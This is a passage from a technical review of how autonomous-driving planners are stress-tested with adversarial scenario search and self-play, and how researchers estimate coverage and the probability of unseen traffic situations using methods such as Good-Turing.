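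Searches that select scenarios by how close they come to a collision have the same tendency. Once a scenario nearly produces a crash, the program keeps altering it and discards others that look less promising. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, divide the search into two stages to avoid this:

1. The program looks for scenarios with as many conflicts as possible. A conflict occurs when two vehicles reach the same place within three seconds of each other. The program creates new ones by making other vehicles slightly faster or slower, so that they arrive at nearly the same time as the car under test.
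2. It takes the scenario with the most conflicts and tries to turn them into collisions, for example by making a vehicle brake sharply just before the point where the paths meet.

The researchers tested the driving system Baidu Apollo in 1,600 simulations per run and averaged the results of three runs. They grouped the collisions that Apollo caused according to the vehicles' paths and actions. On a straight road, they compared their method with two other search programs, AV-Fuzzer and MOSAT, and on a full city map, with Legend, which builds its scenarios from accident reports.

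| Test | Method | Collisions | Types of collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | Two-stage search | 310 | 11 |
| Straight road | MOSAT | 266 | 9 |
| Straight road | AV-Fuzzer | 302 | 5 |
| City map | Two-stage search | 178 | 13 |
| City map | Legend | 110 | 11 |

AV-Fuzzer found almost as many collisions as the two-stage search but fewer than half as many types. Without its first stage, which searches for conflicts, the two-stage search found only seven types on the straight road, so much of its variety came from that stage. Its advantage over Legend is less certain because Legend might do better with more varied accident reports, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. In one straight-road run, the two-stage search found three new types at around the 1,200th simulation, which suggests that 1,600 simulations may not be enough to find them all.

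Quality-diversity search looks for attacks that are varied as well as damaging. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviours into a grid of cells. For attacks on a car, one axis might be the speed of a vehicle that cuts in and the other its distance. The algorithm repeatedly alters a stored attack, runs the new version and finds its cell. It stores the new attack if the cell is empty or if the attack does more damage than the one already there. The algorithm therefore keeps a moderately effective low-speed attack even if a high-speed attack does much more damage. The results depend on the choice of axes, because two attacks that exploit different weaknesses may land in the same cell, and the algorithm then keeps only one.

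*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) combines such an archive with regret. Its program, MADRID, alters situations in a simulated football match and keeps those where the tested agent does much worse than a reference policy. According to the thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), MADRID revealed that TiZero, an advanced football agent, shot poorly from some positions and mishandled the offside rule.

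Most quality-diversity attacks target a fixed system. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) search for varied strategies on both sides of a game. One side evolves against a fixed set of opponents, then some of its best strategies become the opponents for the other side. The original algorithm chose opponents whose games looked different from one another. The new version holds a tournament and chooses strategies that do well against different opponents, because these should pose different challenges.

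In one game, a fast cat that turns slowly chases a slower, more agile mouse. For each set of cats, the researchers took the mouse that was hardest to catch and recorded the best cat's score against it, where a score above 0.5 means a catch. Sets from the new version scored 0.81 and sets from the original scored 0.47, so the original typically left at least one mouse that none of its cats could catch. But the new version did not consistently produce a wider range of challenges. In Pong, the original covered a wider range on one side of the table and a narrower range on the other.

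The Pong results also show how hard it is to remove every weakness from a single policy. Under every selection method, even the most robust player failed to win a point against at least one opponent. The players were very small networks, but each came from a process designed to produce strong and varied opponents.

### Learning from failures that self-play already produces

A planner may fail often enough in ordinary self-play that it needs no adversary to find its weaknesses. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPlay*, started from a driving policy that had already trained for 100 billion steps of self-play. On difficult test tasks it still ran out of time in 23% of runs, often because it hesitated or kept waiting for a gap. More self-play mostly repeated these failures, so the researchers returned to an earlier moment and looked for a way to succeed:

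1. The program uses the policy's own estimates of its future reward to choose where to restart. It finds the last stored moment when the estimate was at least halfway between its recent peak and its value at the failure. If the peak was 10 and the value at the failure was 2, it restarts from the last moment with an estimate of 6 or more.
2. The same policy tries again in five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive, while the other cars react.
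3. The program considers only retries that complete the task without a crash and without causing a new or earlier accident for anyone else. It reruns the best one with fresh random choices and discards it if it fails.
4. The policy learns to imitate the successful retry while driving in its normal style.

A billion further steps of training with CounterPlay raised the policy's score from 58.5 to 66.6 on 1,000 difficult tasks from BehaviorBench, a driving benchmark. The same amount of ordinary self-play raised it only to 58.7, as did self-play in which earlier copies of the policy drove some of the cars. CounterPlay fixed 45.9% of the timeouts, compared with 4.9% for continued self-play. When the retries kept the original driving style, the score reached only 59.8, so most of the gain depended on changing the style.

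Bolder driving does not fully explain the gain. Training the policy to imitate its aggressive style everywhere gave a score of 65.4 but raised the rate of at-fault collisions from 3.75% to 4.46%. CounterPlay lowered the rate to 2.57%, although continued self-play lowered it more, to 2.17%.

Wei and colleagues note that the search can find only recoveries that one of the five hand-chosen styles would produce. It also starts from failures among copies of the policy, none of which is trying to cause a crash, so it may miss weaknesses that only a hostile driver would expose.

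### What the limits leave out

Restrictions keep a simulated adversary from wasting training on hopeless situations, but a real opponent may do what the restrictions rule out. How much this matters depends on the restriction.

Physical limits on the simulated adversary do the least harm. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) describes a test platform that records a car in ordinary traffic, selects a damaging but physically plausible path for a nearby vehicle, and reruns the scene with that vehicle on the new path. A real attacker's car has to obey physics too, so accurate limits exclude few realistic attacks.

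Restricting the search by probability excludes more situations. Adaptive stress testing relies on a model of how other road users normally behave, but a hostile driver chooses a move because it works. In the earlier example, the search passed over the route with the wild move because its probability was only 0.00008, even though a driver who wants a crash can choose that route every time.

Corso and colleagues also tried counting a collision only if the car had broken formal driving rules for long enough beforehand. Without this filter, the car was not at fault in most of the collisions the search found. With it, the search found cases that are much more useful to an engineer, such as a car that failed to stop for a pedestrian because of sensor noise. But the filter also excludes collisions that an attacker could cause without the car being at fault.

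Regret excludes situations in which no policy could have done better, but which situations those are depends on when the scenario begins. If it begins one second before an oncoming driver swerves, a crash may be unavoidable and the regret zero. If it begins five seconds earlier, a more careful planner might have slowed down or moved over, and the same crash counts as a failure. Short scenarios can hide mistakes that the planner made before they begin.

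There is no established rule for how much misbehaviour a driving system should have to handle. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, reviewed 86 papers on searching for dangerous scenarios. They argue that a car should tolerate a certain level of misbehaviour by others, and that its specified operating conditions should cover all of it. But they know of no method for defining those conditions completely, so the line between a fault in the car and a situation it was not meant to handle may be vague.

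The choice of attacker can considerably change a planner's measured crash rate. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) tested a driving planner that had trained against adversarial traffic. The planner crashed in 18.7% of runs with replayed traffic, 20.0% against a simple rule-based attacker and 32.3% against the method's own attacker. A version trained without one component of the method crashed in 16.0% of runs with replayed traffic, a difference within the margin of error, but in 42.3% against the method's own attacker. Tests in replayed traffic alone would not have shown that the full version was safer.

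## What self-play has achieved in simulated driving

The best evidence that self-play can prepare a planner for situations nobody designed comes from Gigaflow, a driving simulator built by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues. Their policy drove 1.6 billion km in training, or about 9,500 years of driving, without seeing any recorded human driving or hand-written scenarios. It then outperformed the best specialised planners on three benchmarks that it had not trained on. Other groups have since confirmed that self-play produces capable drivers, but these drivers often do worse in traffic that behaves differently from the traffic they trained with.

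### How Gigaflow varies its traffic

Gigaflow has only eight maps, with 136 km of road in total, but it stretches, skews and mirrors them at random. Mirroring a map also turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic. The number of road users varies between simulated worlds, and the road users start in random places and head for random destinations.

A single network controls every road user, from pedestrians to heavy trucks. It receives the dimensions, handling and reward weights of the road user it is controlling, so it can drive in many styles. Some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic. The network doesn't receive other drivers' goals or reward weights, so it has to cope with drivers it cannot fully predict. This variety counteracts the tendency of self-play to produce a narrower range of behaviour as the copies become alike.

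The variety still has limits. *SHRED* (2026), which presents a later self-play method, points out that all of Gigaflow's road users share one model of motion and one way of generating goals. Gigaflow's pedestrians, for example, steer like small vehicles.

Most driving is uneventful, and the policy soon has little left to learn from it. Gigaflow therefore discards up to 80% of its samples before training, keeping those with a large positive or negative advantage. Advantage is the difference between how well an action turned out and how well a second network predicted things would go. If difficult merges make up one sample in 1,000, and the filter keeps them all while discarding 80% of all samples, they make up one in 200 of those that remain. Filtering helps the policy learn from rare situations, but only if they occur in the simulated traffic.

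Some skills appeared only after a great deal of driving. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of a highway to merge into one. After 10 billion training steps, cars in the far lane sometimes merged, and after 100 billion they all did so reliably. Merging three streams of traffic without traffic lights took a trillion steps, the full length of training. More self-play therefore reduced the number of situations the policy mishandled, at least when copies of it drove the other cars.

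### Tests on unfamiliar benchmarks

The CARLA benchmark sends a car along routes of one to three kilometres with hand-designed hazards, such as a pedestrian who darts in front of it. The other two benchmarks, nuPlan and Waymax, start from recordings of real traffic and simulate 8 to 14 seconds of driving. In both, many of the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple formula that accelerates a car toward its target speed and slows it as it nears the vehicle ahead.

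The policy was not trained with these simulated drivers or on the real road layouts in nuPlan and Waymax. The recordings also contained perception errors, such as missing traffic-light states. CARLA tested unfamiliar situations less fully because Gigaflow's training maps were variants of CARLA's maps.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision in nuPlan and Waymax and released videos of the failures. The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, and the researchers blamed it for none of them. Nine resulted from sensor noise or invalid starting positions, such as another road user appearing inside the car. In four, a pedestrian who did not react to traffic walked into the car while it was stopped or taking evasive action. In the other two, another road user ran a traffic light.

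In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers attributed 104 to simulated drivers whose behaviour made a crash unavoidable, for example by swerving into the car, and 78 to scenarios that began with a collision already under way. They judged the other five avoidable and the policy's fault, though in these too other factors contributed, such as a vehicle approaching fast from behind.

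The nuPlan benchmark's traffic is easy to handle, which makes the nuPlan result less impressive. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) criticise IDM traffic for lacking the diversity of real driving. PDM, a rule-based planner that cannot change lanes, scores 92.1 out of 100 on a standard nuPlan test with IDM traffic, according to the comparison in Xiaomi EV's *DriveZero* (2026). Gigaflow's policy scores 93.8.

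### Blame and the 17.5-year figure

It is often reasonable to blame the benchmark for a collision when the other vehicles are replayed from recordings. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced the nuPlan benchmark, cites evidence that most interventions in this kind of simulation occur because the replayed vehicles do not react and may drive into the tested car.

Pedestrians and cyclists who darted into the road caused 20% of the policy's infractions in CARLA, and they did not react when the car tried to avoid them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues argue that a planner could prevent these collisions only by overfitting to this type of scenario. However, real people sometimes step out without looking, and a driver who slows down beside a busy sidewalk may avoid hitting them. An engineer looking for faults in the policy can reasonably set these collisions aside, but they still belong in an estimate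 of how often the car would crash.

Gigaflow's best-known result is that its policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. For comparison, the paper cites an average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States, and as little as 24,800 km per crash in San Francisco.

But in this test, every other road user was a copy of the policy. The researchers also reduced the random noise in the vehicles' motion, let the policy make decisions more often than in training, and set every driver's reward weights to prioritise safety. The test therefore included no drivers who run red lights or drive the wrong way. It shows that the copies can share a road safely for a very long time when all of them are careful. Human crash rates are measured on roads that also have careless and drunk drivers.

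The Waymax results suggest that the policy's crash rate depends heavily on the other drivers. Each scenario covers less than 100 metres, so the whole test covers less than 4,410 km of driving. Five avoidable collisions over that distance is at least one every 900 km. This rate is not directly comparable with the 17.5-year figure, because the Waymax scenarios contain perception errors and many difficult interactions. Still, the 17.5-year figure is a poor guide to how often the policy would crash among unfamiliar drivers.

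### A similar system in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed Gigaflow's approach to build a planner for the Estonian city of Tartu. They trained two policies on a map of the city, one for 57 years of driving and the other for 630, using networks about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. On one set of CARLA routes, the two policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100, while Gigaflow's scored 93. In Waymax, the better of the two collided in 2.20% of scenarios, about five times Gigaflow's rate.

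The project differed from the original work in scale, maps, network design and some details of the reward, so its findings do not refute the original result. It is useful mainly because the researchers traced many of the failures to specific causes.

One cause of the red-light violations was a loophole in the reward. The simulator penalised a car for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection, so the policy learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane. More self-play would not have closed the loophole, because the simulator did not penalise this manoeuvre. The loophole accounted for about 16% of the 110 violations the researchers reviewed. Most of the others arose because CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the intersection when the light turns red.

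The policy also relied on other drivers to cooperate. When it tried to overtake a vehicle in CARLA and met oncoming traffic, both cars sometimes braked and then stayed where they were. In other cases it stopped halfway through a tight turn even though it had room to finish. The researchers suspect that such turns were out of distribution for a policy trained only on Tartu's roads.

They then built 63 scenarios in which two copies of the policy would collide at an intersection or roundabout if neither changed speed. The copies never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road, even though the side-road car had a stop line in front of it. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed who gave way in only one scenario. The copies had learned to get through intersections safely without following the rule that human drivers expect. A human on the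 side road, waiting for the main-road car to pass, might be confused when it slows down instead.

Randomising the vehicles' handling during training helped the policy in CARLA, an unfamiliar simulator where the controls behave differently. Each car's response to steering and acceleration varied by up to 10%, and the policy could not observe by how much. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA.

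### Self-play compared with other training

Engineers can also train a planner among vehicles that do not learn. In *DriveZero*, Xiaomi EV started its simulations from recorded scenes and had most other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or follow IDM. The resulting policy scored 94.3 on the nuPlan test where Gigaflow's scored 93.8. Adding a form of self-play, by letting the policy also control some of the other vehicles, brought only a small benefit on nuPlan.

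Xiaomi EV attributes this to the benchmark, because traffic that follows IDM does not reward a planner for interacting naturally. The comparison with Gigaflow also favours the company's policy, because it trained on nuPlan scenes with the same two kinds of traffic that the benchmark uses. Xiaomi EV still used self-play for the version it deployed on a small fleet of real cars, reasoning that replayed and rule-based vehicles do not respond as real drivers do.

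In a more direct comparison, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that their policies caused fewer collisions in the kind of traffic they had trained with. Policies trained only against replayed human traffic caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of tests with replayed traffic, but in 0.8% to 1.2% of tests in which copies of the policy drove all the cars. Policies trained through self-play caused fewer collisions among copies of themselves than with replayed humans.

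Self-play has a clearer advantage over imitating human drivers, because people rarely get into serious trouble and recordings therefore contain few examples of recovery. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, used self-play to fill this gap for planners that work from camera images:

1. They trained a teacher policy by self-play in a simulator similar to Gigaflow, where it received positions and speeds as numbers.
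2. A student policy then drove every car in a simulator that drew vehicles as simple boxes. Wherever the student ended up, the teacher showed how it would continue from there, so the student learned to recover from its own mistakes.
3. The researchers adapted the student's vision to real images and left its planning unchanged.

In HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator built from recordings of real streets, the student's average driving score was 38.5, compared with 35.7 for a planner with the same architecture trained on human driving. In the most extreme category of scenarios, however, the student scored only 21.6 despite its experience of recovery, while the human-trained planner scored 32.5.

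### Unfamiliar traffic

In an earlier project on simulated road users, Cornelisse and others ran self-play across thousands of recorded Waymo scenarios. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting drivers reached their goals more than 99% of the time with very few collisions. Wei and colleagues add that a few minutes of extra training adapted the policy to several rare scenarios designed by hand. This is encouraging, but the adaptation depended on people thinking of those scenarios in advance.

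Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested whether self-play prepares a planner for other kinds of drivers. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, places each planner in eight kinds of traffic. Three are a rule-based model (IDM), a model that imitates human driving, and replayed recordings. The other five come from self-play. One is a policy trained the same way as the tested planner, and the other four use a separate network that drives aggressively, normally, cautiously or in a mixture of the three styles.

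A planner scores zero in a scenario if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise its score depends on comfort and lane-keeping. The table gives average scores out of 100 on 1,000 busy scenarios for a self-play planner and the rule-based planner PDM.

| Surrounding traffic | Self-play planner | PDM |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, trained the same way | 59.5 | 29.2 |
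| Imitation of human driving | 47.2 | 30.4 |
| Aggressive | 46.5 | 20.8 |
| IDM | 45.1 | 24.1 |
| Normal | 42.6 | 14.0 |
| Mixture of three styles | 42.6 | 12.7 |
| Cautious | 40.1 | 8.4 |
| Replayed recordings | 37.1 | 20.7 |

The self-play planner did better than PDM in every kind of traffic, so its training also helped it drive among vehicles that weren't copies of itself. But it scored at least 12 points lower in unfamiliar traffic than in traffic like its own. Its rate of at-fault collisions was also lowest when it drove among drivers trained in the same way and highest when it drove among replayed recordings. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted to its training opponents. However, PDM also scored higher among these self-play drivers than in most other traffic, so some of the difference may be because they are easier for any planner to drive with.

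Longer training did not close the gap between performance in self-play and in IDM traffic. The researchers saved versions of a self-play planner over 100 billion training steps and tested them in both. In self-play, the planner's rate of at-fault collisions was near zero throughout. In IDM traffic, the rate was about ten times higher and did not fall steadily. Adding reward terms for comfort and lane-keeping made the gap even larger.

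These planners did not have Gigaflow's randomised driving styles. Distelzweig and colleagues consider that randomisation highly effective at narrowing the gap, but note that it takes a huge amount of simulation and requires designers to choose the range of styles. Part of the original problem therefore remains, because designers still have to anticipate how drivers might differ.

Wang and colleagues found a similar dependence on cooperative partners. They took a policy that imitated drivers in Boston and adapted it to Singapore by self-play on a map of the city, using no recordings of people driving there. Its success rate rose from 42% to more than 90%. When the other vehicles instead replayed recorded human movements, the adapted policy still did much better than the original but succeeded less often than it did among copies of itself. The researchers suggest that some of its merges depended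 on the other driver making room, which a vehicle replaying a recording cannot do.

Most of the improvement came from staying on the new roads. Off-road failures fell from 36.0% of runs to 0.9%, and collision failures fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Self-play in Boston helped only slightly in Singapore. Practice on one city's roads, like practice with one kind of driver, prepared the policy mainly for similar conditions.

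### Anchoring self-play to human driving

Driving policies trained only with each other can settle on conventions that do not suit people. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with humans. Cornelisse and colleagues give the example of a policy rewarded only for reaching its destination safely. Nothing in that reward penalises driving there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

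Their remedy uses a small amount of human driving. They first train a network, called the anchor, to imitate the recordings, and then train the planner by self-play with the loss

L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ · E[D_KL(τ(·|o) ‖ π_θ(·|o))]

Here L_PPO is the ordinary training loss, π_θ is the planner's policy, τ is the anchor and o is the planner's observation. D_KL grows when the planner assigns a low probability to an action that is likely under the anchor, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. E averages over situations that arise in self-play, so the anchor also influences the planner in situations missing from the recordings.

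Anchoring self-play to only thirty minutes of human driving reduced the rate of at-fault collisions from 2.1% to 0.7% in tests with replayed human traffic. The best anchored policy's collisions were also milder, with 2.0% involving a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% for ordinary self-play. Part of the improvement probably comes from slower driving, since anchored policies took 64 steps on average to finish a scenario and unanchored ones took 38. However, the rate of leaving the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%.

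On the 200 hardest scenarios, the anchored policies caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of runs. Cornelisse and colleagues note that in some of these, a replayed car cut in so abruptly that avoiding it was almost physically impossible.

An anchor may also help separately trained planners drive together. In cross-play, a policy drives with policies from other training runs, which tests whether it depends on conventions specific to its own run. Wang and colleagues repeated their adaptation to Singapore five times and tested all 25 pairings of the resulting policies. Policies did just as well with partners from other runs as with copies of themselves. At one stage of training, for example, both success rates were 94.3%.

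However, all five runs started from the same imitation of human driving, and a penalty like the one above kept them close to it. The researchers attribute the result to this shared starting point. Planners trained from scratch by pure self-play might not drive together as well.

### Hostile drivers

Some of what a policy learns in self-play should carry over to hostile drivers, because they would have to use some of the same moves as other dangerous drivers. A policy that has practised among drivers who run red lights has learned to avoid other drivers' dangerous behaviour, whatever the reason for it.

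But even the most reckless drivers in these simulators are at worst indifferent to crashes, because they earn no reward for causing one. In the Tartu simulator, each driver has a weight between 0 and 1 that sets its penalty for a collision. Drivers with a weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions late in training, although only about a fifth of all pairs of drivers would include one. The other driver's weight made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that a driver has limited ability to avoid a collision without the other's cooperation. A driver who is trying to cause a crash should be even harder to avoid.

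Ordinary drivers also make up for a planner's mistakes. They brake when it misjudges a gap because they don't want to crash, and they rarely have reason to study how a particular planner behaves. None of the tests above rewarded another driver for making the planner fail, so they could miss a weakness that ordinary traffic seldom exposes. In CARLA, the Tartu policy got into a standoff with an oncoming car only when the two happened to meet during overtaking. A driver who had noticed this weakness could block the planner every time it pulled out.

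## Estimating how many situations remain unseen

Researchers have two ways to estimate how much a planner has yet to encounter, which its crash rate in tests does not show. They can measure coverage, the share of a list of important kinds of situation that the planner has met, or they can estimate the missing mass, the probability that the next encounter will be of a kind not yet seen. The two figures can differ greatly. If a planner has met 200 of 1,000 listed kinds, and each of the other 800 occurs once in a million encounters, its coverage is only 20%, but the missing mass is 0.08%.

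### Counting listed situations

*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) builds its list of classes from features that a program can check in a recorded drive, such as whether the car turns left or a pedestrian crosses in front of it. Each combination is a class. Three yes-or-no features give 2³ = 8 classes, so a recording that contains only one class covers 12.5% of them. The researchers arrange the features in a tree, which excludes some impossible combinations, such as a lane change on a single-lane road.

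They tested the measure in CARLA with 100 five-minute simulations on three maps, with random weather and up to 200 vehicles. They analysed every simulation once from each vehicle's viewpoint and split each drive into one segment per junction or stretch of road. This produced 113,767 segments, or 1,104 hours of driving. The table shows how much of this data counted as covered under each of six lists of features.

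| Features on the list | Classes observed |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
| Crossing pedestrians, in all conditions | Over 90% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Roads and other road users together | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

The full list left 3,702 classes unseen, and more driving of the same sort would uncover them slowly. When Schallau and colleagues combined roads with other road users, 15 of the 175 classes that occurred accounted for 85,120 of the 113,767 segments.

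Some gaps may be impossible to fill, because the tree cannot exclude every unrealistic combination and so gives only an upper limit on the number of classes. Other gaps depend on the maps. For example, no segment combined a yield sign with heavy traffic, but the three maps had only one junction with a yield sign, on a small side road. The 26% therefore depends partly on the simulator and the list.

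Changing the list of categories can also raise coverage without any new driving. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories from recordings of German motorways. About 75% of the moments in the recordings belonged to at least one scenario. In the rest, no other vehicle was doing anything on the list. Adding "no vehicle ahead", a sensible category, would raise the figure to 100%, but this would mean only that every moment has a label.

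De Gelder and colleagues also propose a stricter measure, which requires each category to occur at least n times with each of a set of tags, such as a vehicle on the car's left. Coverage was 100% for n = 10 and fell as n increased. Developers can use such a measure to decide which scenarios to collect next.

Speeds and distances vary continuously, so no list can include every value. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, suggest treating each tested scenario as covering a small volume of similar ones. Coverage is then

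r = N_safe / N_required

where N_safe is the number of different tests that the car has passed and N_required is the smallest number of tests that would fill the whole range of operating conditions. Suppose engineers divide each parameter into ten intervals. If they describe a vehicle cutting in by its distance and relative speed, there are 100 cells, and 100 well-chosen tests reach them all. With six parameters there are a million cells, and the same 100 tests reach 0.01% of them.

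Choosing the size of each volume requires an assumption about how similarly the planner behaves within it. A car that brakes safely for an obstacle 20 metres away will probably also do so at 21 metres, but a neural network does not guarantee this. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the field has not agreed on how large a volume one test should represent. They add that some cells can never produce a safe result, for instance because an obstacle appears too close to the car, and that engineers have to confirm these cases separately.

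Counting classes in real driving also requires labelling every scene, and each takes a person 10 to 15 minutes. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, trained a small network to label a scene in about seven seconds from data the car's perception system has already computed. A mostly automated annotator first labelled 10,000 scenes from a fleet of autonomous vehicles for 68 types of conflict, such as a vehicle turning across the car's path. The researchers used these scenes to train and test a large vision-language model, which then labelled another 80,000 scenes, and SCOUT learned from those labels.

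Averaged over groups of conflict types, 18% of the conflicts that SCOUT reported were false, and it missed 21% of the real ones. Such errors do little harm when a type occurs thousands of times, but a single false label can make a rare type look covered when it never occurs in the data. SCOUT also does not estimate what is missing from the data.

### The probability of meeting something new

Coverage by count gives a rare class the same weight as a common one. The standard way to estimate the missing mass comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who worked on it while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, as Painsky (2022) recounts in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*. The Good-Turing estimate is

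missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of encounters and f₁ is the number of types that occurred exactly once. Suppose a test fleet records 100,000 encounters, and 250 types occur once each. The estimate is 250/100,000, so there is about a 0.25% chance that the next encounter will be of a new type.

The method works because an encounter removed at random from the 100,000 can stand in for the next one. Its type is absent from the other 99,999 only if it was one of the 250 whose type occurred only once, and the chance of that is exactly 0.25%. Strictly, this estimates the missing mass of a sample that is one encounter smaller. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, give a bound on the resulting bias, and here that bound is 0.002 percentage points.

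The formula requires no knowledge of how many types exist or how common each one is. Even a small missing mass can matter to a large fleet. If the true missing mass is 0.25%, the fleet has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.9975^1000) of meeting at least one unseen type in its next 1,000 independent encounters.

Chance variation is usually a bigger source of error than bias. In the worst case the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. Lee and Böhme looked for a better formula and found that the expected missing mass depends almost entirely on how many types occurred once, twice, three times and so on:

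f₁/n − f₂/C(n,2) + f₃/C(n,3) − …

Here f₂ is the number of types that occurred twice, and C(n,2) is the number of ways to choose two encounters from n. Good-Turing uses only the first term. Using every term nearly removes the bias, but the result varies too much from sample to sample to be useful. The researchers therefore used a search program to look for formulas that balance bias and variance for each sample. These formulas had about 80% of Good-Turing's mean squared error, or a typical error about 11% smaller. The gain is modest, and Good-Turing remains a good first estimate.

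### How many encounters are enough

Engineers can also calculate how much data they need before a rare type is likely to appear. If a type has probability p, it is absent from n independent encounters with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/p, a result known as the rule of three. For a type that occurs once in 100,000 encounters, engineers need about 300,000 encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

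The coupon collector's problem extends the question to many types at once. A collector draws coupons at random and wants to know how many draws it will take to get at least one of each kind. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied this to motorway traffic:

1. A neural network sorted 9,841 three-second scenarios from German motorways into categories. The researchers trained three versions, which used 64, 128 and 253 categories.
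2. They calculated the frequency of each category and added an imaginary one that was missing from the data, with a probability that they chose.
3. A program drew categories at random until every one had appeared, including the imaginary one. It repeated this 100,000 times and reported how many draws were enough in 95% of the repetitions.

| Known categories | Missing category occurs once in 1,000 | Once in 10,000 | Once in 100,000 |
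|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

In the last column, the missing category is much rarer than all the others, so it alone determines the answer, and the rule of three gives almost the same figure. In the first column, the known categories matter more. A finer division creates rarer categories, and a category with only one of the 9,841 examples would by itself require about 29,500 draws, which probably explains the jump from 64 to 128 categories. Roßberg and colleagues conclude that developers should use as few categories as they can without grouping dissimilar scenarios together, but they know no reliable way to find that number.

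The researchers in this study balanced their data to contain roughly equal numbers of left lane changes, right lane changes and vehicles staying in lane. Ordinary motorway driving consists mostly of staying in lane, so some categories are rarer in traffic than in the calculation and would take longer to appear.

The calculation also adds only one missing category, while real traffic may have many. If 1,000 unseen types each occur once in 100,000 encounters, about 50 will still be missing after 300,000 encounters. About 990,000 encounters are needed for a 95% chance of seeing them all. Painsky describes a correction to the rule of three for this case, which replaces the 3 with ln(k/0.05) for k types, or about 9.9 for 1,000. Since nobody knows how many kinds of traffic situation exist, Painsky also derives a limit on the probability of the most common unseen type that holds for any number of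 types.

### Lessons from software testing

Software testers have used these methods on much larger samples. A fuzzer is a program that tries to make another program fail by generating huge numbers of inputs for it. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to an ecologist's survey of a rainforest. Each input is like a captured animal, and each distinct behaviour, such as a path through the program's code, is like a species. The number of paths that only one input has followed then gives an estimate of the probability that the next input will follow a new path.

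If the fuzzer has found no bugs, any bug would count as a new species. The estimate is therefore also an upper limit on the chance that the next input will reveal a bug. Testers can set a target, such as one in 100 million, and use other formulas from ecology to predict how many more inputs they need to reach it. A developer could do the same for types of planner failure in simulation.

Böhme tested the approach by running AFL, a popular fuzzer, on six security-critical programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates had fairly low bias and became more accurate as AFL generated more inputs. However, AFL does not choose its inputs independently. When an input reaches new code, AFL makes variations of it, which are more likely to reach other new code nearby, an effect called adaptive bias.

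Later work found that adaptive bias distorts estimates more than the 2018 results suggested. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) reports that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the remaining risk for fuzzers like AFL, because the chance of finding a particular error rises during testing. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level may have needed to test orders of magnitude longer.

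The same researchers propose two new classes of estimator that correct for the bias. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues instead use the collected data to simulate many testing runs in which the inputs do not depend on earlier results. They base their forecast for the real run on these simulations.

Other researchers have suggested that testers can wait until the bias fades, which supposedly happens once the number of types seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. This rule is a conjecture until someone tests it, and *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to do so on programs whose reachable code is known in advance.

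Adversarial simulation for planners has the same problem, because each new scenario depends on earlier results. An engineer who divided the number of collision types found only once by the number of simulations would not get a valid estimate of the missing mass in ordinary traffic. The engineer could get a valid estimate from a separate sample of randomly drawn encounters and still use the search to find failures.

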